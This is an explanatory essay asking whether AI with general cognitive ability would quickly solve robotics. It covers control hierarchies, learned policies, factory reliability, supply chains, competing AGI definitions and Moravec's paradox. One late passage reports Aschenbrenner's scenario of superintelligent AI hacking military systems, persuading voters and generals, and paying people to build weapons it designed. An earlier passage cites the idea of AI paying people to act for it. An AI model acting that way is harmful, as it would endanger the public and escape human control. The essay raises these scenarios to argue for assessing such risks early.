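# Would AI with general cognitive ability quickly solve robotics?

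## What it takes to make a useful robot

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically. Industrial robots have welded and painted cars for decades, mostly by repeating fixed motions on parts that arrive in the same place every time. Jobs where objects shift, bend or vary have been much harder to automate.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Many definitions leave out physical skill. One defence of this is that an AI as good as the best human researchers would soon design capable robots and write the software to run them. How soon it could do so depends on what making a robot involves.

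Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical entity that can sense itself or the world and physically affect the world. A robot needs a structure, a power source, sensors, computers fast enough to respond in time, and actuators, which are the parts that produce force or motion, such as the motor in a joint. A control system uses the sensor readings to control the actuators.

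### From sensor to motor: a plug in a car door

One job on a car assembly line is to push a plug into a socket in the door. The plug is attached to a wire harness, a bundle of cables that carries power and signals around the car. People still do most of this work by hand, because cables flop about, connectors come in many shapes, and too much force breaks them. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a standard industrial arm with a two-fingered gripper.

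The arm gets its information from a cheap webcam pointed at the socket and a sensor in the wrist that measures how hard the plug pushes along three axes and twists about three axes. Engineers call those six numbers a wrench. The images and wrenches go to the control policy, the program or neural network that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Here the policy is a neural network, and it outputs a target wrench, which is how hard the gripper should push and twist a moment from now.

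A simpler program, the force controller, then makes the arm follow that target. It computes

u = C(ŵ − w)

where ŵ is the target wrench, w is the wrench that the sensor has just measured, C is the controller's rule for correcting the difference, and u is the resulting command to the arm. If the plug catches on the rim of the socket, the measured force rises above the target and the controller eases off. The motors turn, the plug shifts by a fraction of a millimetre, the sensors read again, and the loop repeats until the plug is in.

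### Where the policy comes from

An engineer can write the policy by hand. *Delta6* (2026), a paper on a low-cost force-sensing attachment for robot arms, gives a typical procedure for fitting a peg into a tight hole. The robot lowers the peg until it feels a small force from the rim. It then keeps that force constant while moving the peg outward in a spiral and twisting it slightly back and forth. When the force drops, the peg has reached the hole, and the robot inserts it in tiny steps while the controller keeps stray forces and torques near zero.

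Recipes like this work, but an expert has to choose the numbers in them (how wide a spiral, how much pressure) and usually adjust them by trial and error, often repeating the process for the next connector. An earlier hand-tuned search by Kernbach and colleagues succeeded in 76.7% of attempts.

Their newer system uses imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. A person controlled the arm with a six-way joystick (teleoperation) and recorded up to 300 successful insertions. Training then minimized the mean squared error between the network's predicted wrenches and the recorded ones. The system achieved a success rate above 90% across five connector types, with starting positions up to 20 mm and 10 degrees out of place. Rule-based searches typically handle errors of about 2 mm.

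When a robot learns by copying demonstrations, its errors compound. A small early mistake puts it in a position that no demonstration covered, which makes the next prediction worse. One common remedy, which the Stuttgart team also used, is for the network to predict several steps ahead and the robot to execute only the first before the network predicts again.

The 90% success rate also applies to only part of a line worker's task. The robot began each trial with the plug already in its gripper, under fixed lighting. In the car door, a trial counted as a success when the plug was about 80% of the way in, because the gripper's fingers hit the door at that point. The experiment did not include closing the latch or checking the electrical contact.

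In reinforcement learning, the policy doesn't have to copy every action. It tries things, a formula called the reward function scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because this can take a huge number of attempts, many of them clumsy, developers often run it in simulation. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the American humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a balance and movement controller that was trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Figure trained the network to track more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, rather than writing separate reward functions for walking, crouching and reaching. The trained network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

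Simulations never quite reproduce real friction or real cables, and a policy that does well in simulation often does worse on a real robot. This drop in performance is called the simulation-to-reality gap. To narrow it, Figure varied the simulated conditions widely across environments so that the network could not depend on any single version of the physics. This has worked well for walking and balance. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review is more cautious about simulation in general, and argues that its reliability depends on calibration against extensive real-world data.

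Reinforcement learning can also refine a conventional controller without replacing it. In *A robust and compliant robotic assembly control strategy for batch precision assembly* (2025), a learned policy adjusted the settings of a force controller during tight-fit assembly. Contact forces fell and the parts went in without significant jamming. Kernbach's team sees imitation as a first stage, followed by reinforcement learning.

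Each of these policies handles one job or one family of movements. A vision-language-action model is meant to handle a wider range. It is a neural network that takes in images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026), a survey of the data behind such models, writes this as a = π(o, l), where the policy π turns an observation o and a language instruction l into an action a. Developers commonly start from a vision-language model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on robot demonstrations. Figure's *Helix* describes a model that learned from about 500 hours of teleoperation. When asked to pick up "the desert item", the robot reached for a toy cactus, a connection the model had learned from the internet data rather than the teleoperation.

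Robot models that can handle a wide range of tasks are not necessarily precise. Kernbach and colleagues cite earlier results in which vision-language-action models inserted electrical plugs 80% of the time but USB connectors only 25% of the time. The difficulty is partly that robot data is scarce compared with the text available to language models.

### Why a fast controller sits beneath a slow planner

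Large models also take time to run. The vision-language model in Helix has 7 billion parameters and produces an output seven to nine times a second. A hand moving at 10 centimetres a second travels more than a centimetre between outputs, which is too far if it is inserting a plug with a millimetre or two to spare. At 200 outputs a second it would travel half a millimetre, and at 1,000 a tenth of a millimetre.

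Figure describes the large models as "general, but not fast" and the small policies that move robots as fast but not general. Like many other developers, it stacks the two. In Helix 02, the top layer interprets the scene and the instruction, then passes down a goal. A middle layer combines that goal with camera images, touch and joint positions, and sets targets for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer turns those targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. *LeVERB* (2025), a paper on controlling humanoids through language, points out that delay is especially troublesome for a machine that has to balance.

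The bottom layer can be a classical controller, which calculates movements from a mathematical model of the robot, instead of a neural network. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of such systems, places classical control in this layer. In one navigation system it describes, a planner picks a point in the camera image twice a second, a policy turns the point into waypoints 30 times a second, and a classical controller steers the robot along them.

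In a layered system, the scene has changed by the time the fast layer uses the planner's output. Several groups, including Figure, therefore build the expected delay into training. Layering still seems worthwhile. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that one layered system, HiRT, raised success on unfamiliar tasks with moving objects from 48% to 75%. The same survey notes that a controller's advertised frequency is not its reaction time, because the whole path from sensor to motor adds delay.

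Some robots don't use a layered system. *VLAMotor* (2026), a paper on testing vision-language-action models, distinguishes layered models from "monolithic" ones, in which a single network maps images and instructions directly to actions. *RoboMATCH* (2026) considers an even simpler setup, in which a general-purpose model controls the robot with no learned fast policy underneath. The length of each burst of movement then has to vary with the task, from short near delicate contact to longer in open space.

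An AGI would fit most naturally into the top layer, where better reasoning does improve performance. *Towards Agentic Robots* reports that Google DeepMind halved the total failure rate of its Gemini Robotics 1.5 system by replacing a general model in the planning role with one specialised in physical reasoning. But a planner that responds eight times a second is too slow to detect a plug starting to jam, however well it reasons. The AGI would also have to build or train the fast layer, which is a research task rather than a matter of controlling the robot.

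### Control, bodies and production

"Solving robotics" can mean controlling existing robots well, designing better bodies, or building and maintaining robots in large numbers. A company can succeed at one of these and fail at the others, though people often treat them as the same problem.

Factory work demands more of a robot's control than a laboratory demonstration does. Figure's second-generation humanoid loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant in Spartanburg. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the requirements for the job: a full cycle in 84 seconds, parts placed to within 5 mm, more than 99% of loads correct in each shift, and no human interventions. A ten-hour shift allows about 430 cycles. At 99% success, about four loads per shift would go wrong. At the 90% success rate of the connector experiment, about 43 would, and someone would have to stand by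 the robot to correct them.

In Google DeepMind's November 2026 trial with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins in the order the line needed them, with a success rate of 96%, which falls between those figures. But the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the company had not disclosed the number of trials or the pace of the line. Solving control would mean production-level reliability on many jobs, including jobs nobody had prepared the robot for.

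A robot's body sometimes limits what it can do. Dexterity, the ability to handle varied objects with fine control of motion and force, depends on what the hand can sense as well as on the policy controlling it. Figure's third-generation robot has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that respond to a weight of three grams. Figure says these let the robot do tasks it could not do before, such as picking a single pill out of an organiser when its fingers block the view from its head.

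A useful robot also needs a body that is durable, affordable and able to run long enough to do its work. Over more than 1,250 hours at BMW, the part of Figure's robot that failed most often was the forearm, where the company had packed three axes of movement, electronics and moving cables into a small space that was hard to keep cool. Figure removed the circuit board and moving cables from the forearm in its next model. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts average humanoid prices as high as $200,000 in 2024 and lists limited battery life among the barriers to household use. It adds that robots of other shapes handle many repetitive jobs better than humanoids.

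Once a prototype works, robots still have to be produced and maintained, and better software doesn't solve the supply problems involved. Robots need motors with strong magnets, and China dominates the mining and processing of the rare earth elements in those magnets. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* points out that Google makes robot software but no robots, that many of the bodies it might run on come from China, and that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots.

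The more robots there are, the more repairs they need. Suppose a million robots each work ten hours a day and need repair once every 1,000 hours, which would be respectable for a complicated machine. That comes to 10,000 repairs a day, and enough technicians and spare parts to carry them out. Solving robotics therefore means keeping millions of robots running and building an industry that can replace them as they wear out.

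### Why the delays need not add up

The three kinds of work can go on at the same time. Figure had robots at the BMW plant within six months of first switching on the model, and the faults that appeared there shaped the next model. In *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka describes the next model's development as also running in parallel at the plant and at Figure.

Developers can also work on control before the robot's body is final. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that a version of Google DeepMind's model adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. These figures come from the developer and apply to arms, not walking humanoids. Still, they suggest that much of what a policy learns on today's robots would carry over to better ones.

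How much time AI could save depends on how much of the work can overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that good control takes four years to develop, a good body takes three, and factories and suppliers take five. The project would take twelve years if these were done in order and five if they were done in parallel. Real projects fall in between, because a factory can't order tooling for a hand whose design keeps changing, and testers can't find a fault that appears after 1,000 hours of wear until they have run the robot that long. If AI cut the control work from four years to one, the project would finish three years sooner if done in order but no sooner if done in parallel, because the factories and suppliers would still take five years.

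## Why many definitions of general intelligence leave out physical skill

If factories and suppliers limit how quickly robots spread, AI could do nearly all cognitive work for years before capable robots became common. Whether that AI would count as AGI depends on the definition, and the best-known definitions differ greatly in how they treat physical work.

### What each definition requires

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud described AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in almost any part of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. His definition covers only the parts of an operation that need human intelligence, even though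 factories and armies also do a great deal of physical work. An AI that planned a factory's production from a computer might therefore meet the definition without doing any physical work.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Much valuable work is physical, and the charter doesn't exclude it. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company that expected AGI to solve robotics might also close its robotics team and work on AGI first. The word "most" is a stronger reason to think the definition doesn't require physical skill. If physical jobs made up 40% of the value of all work, an AI that outperformed people only at the other jobs would still meet OpenAI's standard.

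Morris and colleagues propose their own scale, on which a "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. Higher levels require performance at the 90th percentile, the 99th, and finally above that of any human. They think physical ability makes a system more general, but they don't require it. They accept that an AI may turn out to need a body to learn some things about the world, but even then their definition wouldn't require one. They also want AGI to be defined by what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so the definition doesn't require building robots in large numbers either.

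*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its AGI score gives a 10% weight to each of ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory, vision, hearing and speed. The score doesn't test physical skill, so a system could reach 100% without ever having moved an object. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

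"A Definition of AGI" leaves out motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is a good reason to leave out a robot's body, but a weaker one for leaving out its control policy, the software that decides how the body moves. That software is closer to a mind than to an actuator, since one policy can jam a plug that another inserts using the same arm and sensors. The test also includes a skill close to motor control, because its speed category covers how quickly and accurately an AI can move a pointer such as a virtual mouse.

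In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including engineering. It works on its own for days or weeks and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design new ones.

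A few tests do require physical skill. The coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five tasks for AGI, including working as a competent cook in any kitchen. Marcus later co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which has no such task. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the criteria for one question about the arrival of AGI include assembling a model car. The system is allowed suitable actuators, so this task mainly tests control.

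### How the physical part dropped out

Some early AI researchers expected machines with general intelligence to do physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and "grease a car".

According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, "AGI" became popular around 2000 among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to broadly capable, humanlike machines. But robots still struggled to handle objects, an instance of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines. Once it was obvious that this would continue, she says, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical skills. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later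 whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet.

If Mitchell is right, people dropped physical skill from the definition because it was hard. Morris and colleagues give this some support in *Levels of AGI*, where they decide not to require physical abilities just after remarking that these seem to lag behind. The dates fit this explanation less well, because Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised a purely cognitive definition among computer scientists as early as 2001, 17 years before OpenAI's broader wording. Narrow and broad definitions have existed side by side for most of the term's history.

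Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill because they want to measure the mind. That is a better reason than difficulty, which alone is a poor reason to drop a requirement. Another defence is the prediction that physical skill would arrive soon after cognitive skill, so requiring it would hardly change the date when AI met the definition.

### The argument that robots would soon follow

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, makes this prediction in *Situational Awareness*. He once had some sympathy for the view that slow progress in robotics would limit AI's effects on the physical world, but now thinks that robot hardware is well on its way to being solved and that the remaining problem is mainly machine learning. Because robot data is scarce, developers need cleverer training methods than the ones that worked for language models.

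Aschenbrenner thinks that if people haven't found those methods by the time AGI arrives, hundreds of millions of AIs doing research very likely will. Some of them would be superintelligences, AIs far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. He allows for "a few years of delay" while they solve the machine-learning problems, test robots in the physical world, and wait for ordinary factories to build the first robots, which could then build more factories. The scenario *AI 2027* relies on a similarly short delay.

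Some writers define AGI by its effect on the whole economy, including physical industries. This definition depends on their forecast that highly capable robots will arrive no more than a few years after AI can handle most knowledge work. They expect this partly because they think investors would spend heavily on such robots once they looked achievable.

The full argument has five premises and a conclusion:

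1. An AGI would be as good as the best human researchers at robotics and machine learning.
2. Developers could run it in very large numbers, at higher speed than people work and at a price they could afford.
3. Most of what today's robots lack is better software and better designs, which more research can supply.
4. Physical testing and the first round of production would add only a few years.
5. Companies and investors would pay for all this as soon as success looked likely.
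6. Therefore capable robots would follow AGI within a few years, and a definition that ignores physical skill would announce AGI too early by only that much.

### AI as researcher and AI as operator

In this argument, AI is a researcher that invents better control policies and better robot bodies. AI could also operate existing machines, much as a person drives a teleoperated one. Amodei raises both possibilities in reply to the objection that an AI without a body could do little in the physical world. He says it could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. He adds in a footnote that AI could pay people to do what it wants, which would get physical work done without solving robotics.

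An AI operator doesn't have to invent anything, so it could start controlling robots as soon as it was good enough. It would be limited by the number of robots in the world and by what their bodies can do with better control. An AI researcher takes longer to have any effect but can raise both limits.

Large models produce only a few outputs a second, but a slow operator can still control a robot arm if the arm moves slowly and a faster controller handles the motors. People take about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, yet a person with a joystick could guide the plugs into their sockets in the connector experiment. An operator this slow could not, however, keep a stumbling humanoid upright.

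Teleoperation also makes it harder to say which definitions are purely cognitive. A teleoperator drives a robot arm from a computer with a screen and a joystick, so if AGI means doing whatever a person can do at a computer, it arguably includes some physical skill. Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" comes close to this, because such an AI would carry out remote operations with more skill than the most capable people. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, however, an AI could score 100% and still drive a robot badly.

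### What more researchers could add

Top human roboticists haven't solved robotics. An AI that only matched one of them would add one more expert to a field that has many. Whether AI researchers could solve robotics quickly therefore depends mostly on how many can run, how fast they work and how much they cost.

An AI would still need expert ability to solve robotics, and some definitions of AGI don't guarantee it. Hendrycks and colleagues expressly exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how from their standard. Most well-educated adults couldn't design a robot hand, so an AI could meet that standard and be no use to a robotics laboratory. A Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's scale would match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, but robotics research could be one of the exceptions. METR's *AGI*, an overview by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the term for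 AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even complex projects that last months. That level of ability would probably be enough, and that of Amodei's powerful AI certainly would. Someone could reasonably accept the argument for powerful AI and reject it for an AGI that only matches an educated adult.

If, for illustration, 10,000 people do advanced robotics research and a developer runs a million AI researchers at ten times human speed, the AI researchers would put in as much thinking time in one year as the human field does in 1,000 years. They would make far less than 1,000 years of progress, because many would have the same ideas and all would have to wait for tests on real machines.

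Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how much the waiting matters. Suppose a project would take T years at today's pace. A fraction p of that time goes on physical steps that AI can't speed up, and AI does everything else s times faster. The project then takes

T × (p + (1 − p)/s)

years. Take a project with 20 years left to run. If physical steps account for 30% of the time, making everything else a hundred times faster cuts the total to about six years. Making it a thousand times faster saves less than two further months. If physical steps account for only 10%, the hundredfold speed-up cuts the total to just over two years. With 20 years of work left, Aschenbrenner's "few years" would require physical steps to take up a small share of it.

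That share isn't fixed. A thousand test robots can do in a day what would take one robot nearly three years, and better theories or simulations could make some tests unnecessary. Long endurance tests are harder to split among robots. The share also depends on how much of the remaining problem is software. Aschenbrenner gives no measurements to support the claim that hardware is nearly solved. The repeated forearm failures in Figure's robot at BMW are only mild evidence against it, because Figure redesigned the part for its next model. If robot bodies still need several inventions, AI researchers could work on those too, but more of the work would be building things and waiting to see whether they break.

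### How close AI is to doing the research

Some evidence on the first two premises comes from AI companies, which use AI agents in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks its coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct code with little human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

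From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Robotics also needs code that runs finished models, because a model has to run fast enough to control a moving machine.

These are large gains for seven months, though OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they hand over, so better agents may not explain all of the rise. AI agents also remain well short of the best human researchers. Developing a new robot hand or a new way of training policies takes months. If a week-long project had five stages of about six hours each, and agents completed each stage 35% of the time with nobody correcting their failures, about one project in 200 would succeed. This estimate is too pessimistic because real agents can retry and check their work, but it shows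 why a fair success rate on one day's work doesn't mean agents can run a research programme. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

The agents are already valuable. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents, the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

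AI agents are also expensive. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 and nearly $6 million. OpenAI's own costs may well be lower, and one researcher can run many agents at once. Still, running hundreds of millions of AI researchers would require a much lower price per unit of useful work.

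OpenAI's figures also describe research done almost entirely on computers. An agent can test an idea for a training method in a data centre. Research on robot control policies is partly like this, at least while it stays in simulation, but research on robot bodies is much less so. Rapid progress in OpenAI's figures would therefore be weak evidence of how fast AI could develop a better robot hand.

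### Definitions, forecasts and what people use them for

Even if the argument is sound and capable robots arrive three years after AGI, that wouldn't settle how to define AGI. A definition sets what a word covers. It can be useful or confusing, but later events can't prove it false the way they can prove a forecast false.

The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't depend on the forecast that AI would quickly solve robotics. They state that their score doesn't directly predict automation, and it would measure the same thing even if robots took another thirty years. Similarly, METR's definition covers non-physical work, and METR lists robots that can do virtually all physical tasks as something AGI could lead to, especially if AI automates robotics research. Under a definition that covers the whole economy, however, a delay in robotics would also delay AGI.

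Leaving out physical skill is right for some purposes, such as assessing severe risks. METR's list of these risks includes help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation, and most of the danger from them comes from cognitive ability. Aschenbrenner likewise argues that superintelligent AI without robots could hack military systems, persuade voters and generals, and pay a person to make a weapon it had designed. If a government took AGI seriously only after a machine passed a physical test, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, it could be years too late.

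Leaving out physical skill misleads people who use the term "AGI" to plan for work. A company could announce AGI, correctly by its own definition, while still needing electricians to wire its data centres. An apprentice who took the announcement to mean that AI could do any job might give up a trade that would stay in demand for years. Even a three-year delay between AGI and robots that can do the work, though short in the history of technology, would last about as long as an apprenticeship.

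Mitchell points out that the choice of definition could also change how policies apply. For example, a law might pay displaced workers once AGI arrives. Under a cognitive definition, a builder might qualify years before any robot could lay bricks, while an accountant who lost a job to AI might wait years for the first payment if the law used the coffee test.

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because some definitions include physical skill and others don't. One person might count only cognitive work and expect AGI in 2029, while another requires a robot to assemble a model car and expects AGI in 2032. Their forecasts differ by three years, but they may expect the same events in the same order.

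## Moravec's paradox and AI that designs robots

The forecast that robots would soon follow AGI assumes that an AI good at research in general would also be good at robotics research. People often cite Moravec's paradox, an old observation about AI, as a reason to doubt this.

The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the original version, from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance on intelligence tests" or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility (quoted by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, 2026).

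*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes the early research behind Moravec's paradox. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to television cameras and robot arms. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, roughly equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

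### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec attributes the paradox to the age of each skill. Animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to organise large parts of the brain very efficiently for those tasks. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it badly. People don't notice this because almost everyone can see and walk, while few can play chess well. Human performance is therefore a much lower standard for a computer to meet in reasoning than in movement.

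In *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024), then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, argues that this is partly right but that a skill's age isn't enough. Basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil says selection must also have strongly favoured improvement in the skill, and being good at communicating is little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it.

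Erdil also explains why the old skills look easy. People judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best performers are than the typical one. Strong selection has left little variation in muscle control, so nearly everyone does it well and it seems easy. Mathematics seems hard because one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another.

From this, Erdil derives a rough order of automation. The abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research, come early, along with software engineering, writing novels and parts of senior management. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons comes later. Erdil calls the picture speculative, but it has held up fairly well so far. Newman (2026) wrote in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that, as of September 2026, virtually all visible AI progress was still in knowledge work. In *Physical Learning for Robotics*, the roboticist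 Michael Posa (2025) says that robots can't match a toddler's dexterity and that the gap between abstract and embodied AI is widening.

### From the paradox to a case against AI-designed robots

If the paradox holds, an AI's skill at mathematics or code is poor evidence that it can control a hand. Its training data may also lack much of what it would need to know. The robot-software company Physical Intelligence argues this in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). A student can start from an expert violinist's instructions but still has to practise. Nobody posts directions online for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words.

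The company has some experimental support for this. It trained its robot model on demonstrations of household tasks such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, with under nine hours of data for most tasks. The model succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, while a standard vision-language model with no earlier training on robots never succeeded. Knowledge from the internet was therefore far from enough, even with some demonstrations added. However, the company was testing its own product, and its baseline was a model that learned to copy movements. An AI acting as a researcher could have noticed that the model needed more robot data and arranged to collect it.

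Performing a skill and designing a system that acquires it are different abilities. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. Physical Intelligence's engineers can't explain how they spread peanut butter any better than anyone else, but they built a system that learned to do it. They did this by collecting data, writing code and running experiments. Much of that is the kind of work Erdil expects AI to take over early, so the paradox gives some reason to expect good AI robotics researchers before good robots.

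Those researchers might be slower or more expensive than the argument for fast progress assumes. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that AI's advantage shrinks as it takes on tasks closer to what the brain does well. He estimates that computers work at billions of times human speed in arithmetic, about 1,000 times in translation, and less than ten times in longer research tasks that an AI agent does on its own. If robotics research is at the slow end of this range, a million AI researchers would need an enormous amount of computing power. But even a tenfold speed advantage would matter a great deal in a field with a limited number of experts.

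### How long an engineered search would take

Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce animals that move well, but that doesn't mean engineers or AIs would need nearly as long.

Erdil's argument about the genome helps explain why. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so genes can't specify the strength of each connection. They can specify the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts, and each person learns most movements during life. Evolution's long search was mainly for a body and a way of learning. A designer who found a good way of learning wouldn't have to repeat that search for each new skill.

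Natural selection is also a slow way to search. Erdil notes that antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread through bacteria in a laboratory, even when they badly need it. Engineers can plan, borrow a design from another field and change many things at once. Moravec (1998) points out that people can also copy what one robot has learned to other robots, whereas each animal has to learn for itself.

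Engineers can already train some movements quickly. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes training a humanoid's full walking policy in simulation, including rough ground and random pushes, in 15 minutes on one graphics processor. That time excludes the decades people spent developing simulators, learning methods and the robot itself. An AI that had to invent the equivalent for hands might also need a long time, but nobody could work out how long from the time evolution took.

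Lack of computing power no longer seems to be the main obstacle either. Moravec estimated in 1991 that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second. Erdil's range for the brain is 10 to 1,000 times higher, and he says a single Nvidia H100, a processor used in AI data centres, is roughly as powerful as a brain. An H100 therefore exceeds Moravec's estimate, yet robots still lack a toddler's dexterity. Closing much of the remaining gap must depend on better learning methods, more data or better bodies.

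### Narayanan's criticism

Narayanan thinks the paradox is "neither true nor useful". Nobody has tested it by taking a fair sample of tasks and comparing how hard they are for people and for AI. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as judging the brightness of an image, or to tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices. They concentrate on tasks where people and machines differ, so the pattern they notice reflects their choice of tasks.

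A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so human difficulty and AI difficulty are uncorrelated. If researchers ignore the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the remaining 200 show a perfect negative correlation.

This is a serious problem for the paradox as a law about all tasks. It matters less when comparing research with physical jobs, because employers decided those tasks were worth paying for, regardless of what AI researchers found interesting. Neglect also can't fully explain why robots fell behind. The researchers who attached arms to their computers in the 1970s wanted the robots to work, and were shocked when they barely did.

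Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired solved problems with fixed and complete rules, such as stacking blocks. Reasoning about law or science requires common sense, which has been hard to build into AI, and abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without it. Narayanan therefore doubts that AI will soon replace expert researchers. OpenAI's agents have recently improved on research tasks, which is some evidence against this, although software work often gives the quick, clear feedback that Narayanan agrees helps AI improve. If he is right that reasoning depends on evolutionarily older abilities, an AGI might already have some of the understanding of the physical world that robots need.

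His best counterexample is computer vision. People used to cite it as a standard case of Moravec's paradox, until performance at recognising objects rose sharply around 2012. He calls it "false comfort" to assume that robotics can't improve as suddenly. This is a good reason not to assume that a problem that has been hard so far will stay hard for decades. But the history of computer vision also suggests that better ideas may not be enough. Most of the ideas behind the breakthrough existed in the 1980s, and researchers had to wait for graphics processors powerful enough to make them work. AI researchers might similarly find a good method for training robot hands and then have to wait for the data or the hardware.

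### Backflips and stairs

A version of the paradox also appears within robotics. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) reports that many robots that could do a backflip still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. At a conference in December 2025, Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, explained the difference by saying that a person on a staircase uses vision to "continuously correct" each movement. During a backflip, a robot mostly has to control its own body in empty space, which *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes as a physics problem computers have handled well for decades.

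Pathak had a commercial interest in the contrast. Four months earlier, Skild AI's *One Model, Any Scenario* (2025) had said that hardly any humanoids could reliably climb any type of staircase, and presented the company's own vision-based model for climbing them. But other researchers' results support his explanation. In *Explicit Stair Geometry Conditioning for Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a humanoid that measured the steps with a depth camera succeeded on irregular outdoor stairs 93% of the time, compared with 20% for one using a policy that couldn't see them.

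Robots soon became good at climbing stairs. In January 2026, the robot in *FastStair* (2026) ran up 33 steps in 12 seconds, and the one in *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) climbed and descended stairs in 20 trials without falling. By November, *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported 98 successes in 100 trials on stairs, gaps, a platform and stepping stones. In some of those trials, the robot walked backwards on stairs it couldn't see, so continuous vision isn't always necessary. Robots were less reliable on longer routes. In *RPL* (2026), where one misstep ended the attempt, a humanoid completed a 50-metre course in six out of ten runs.

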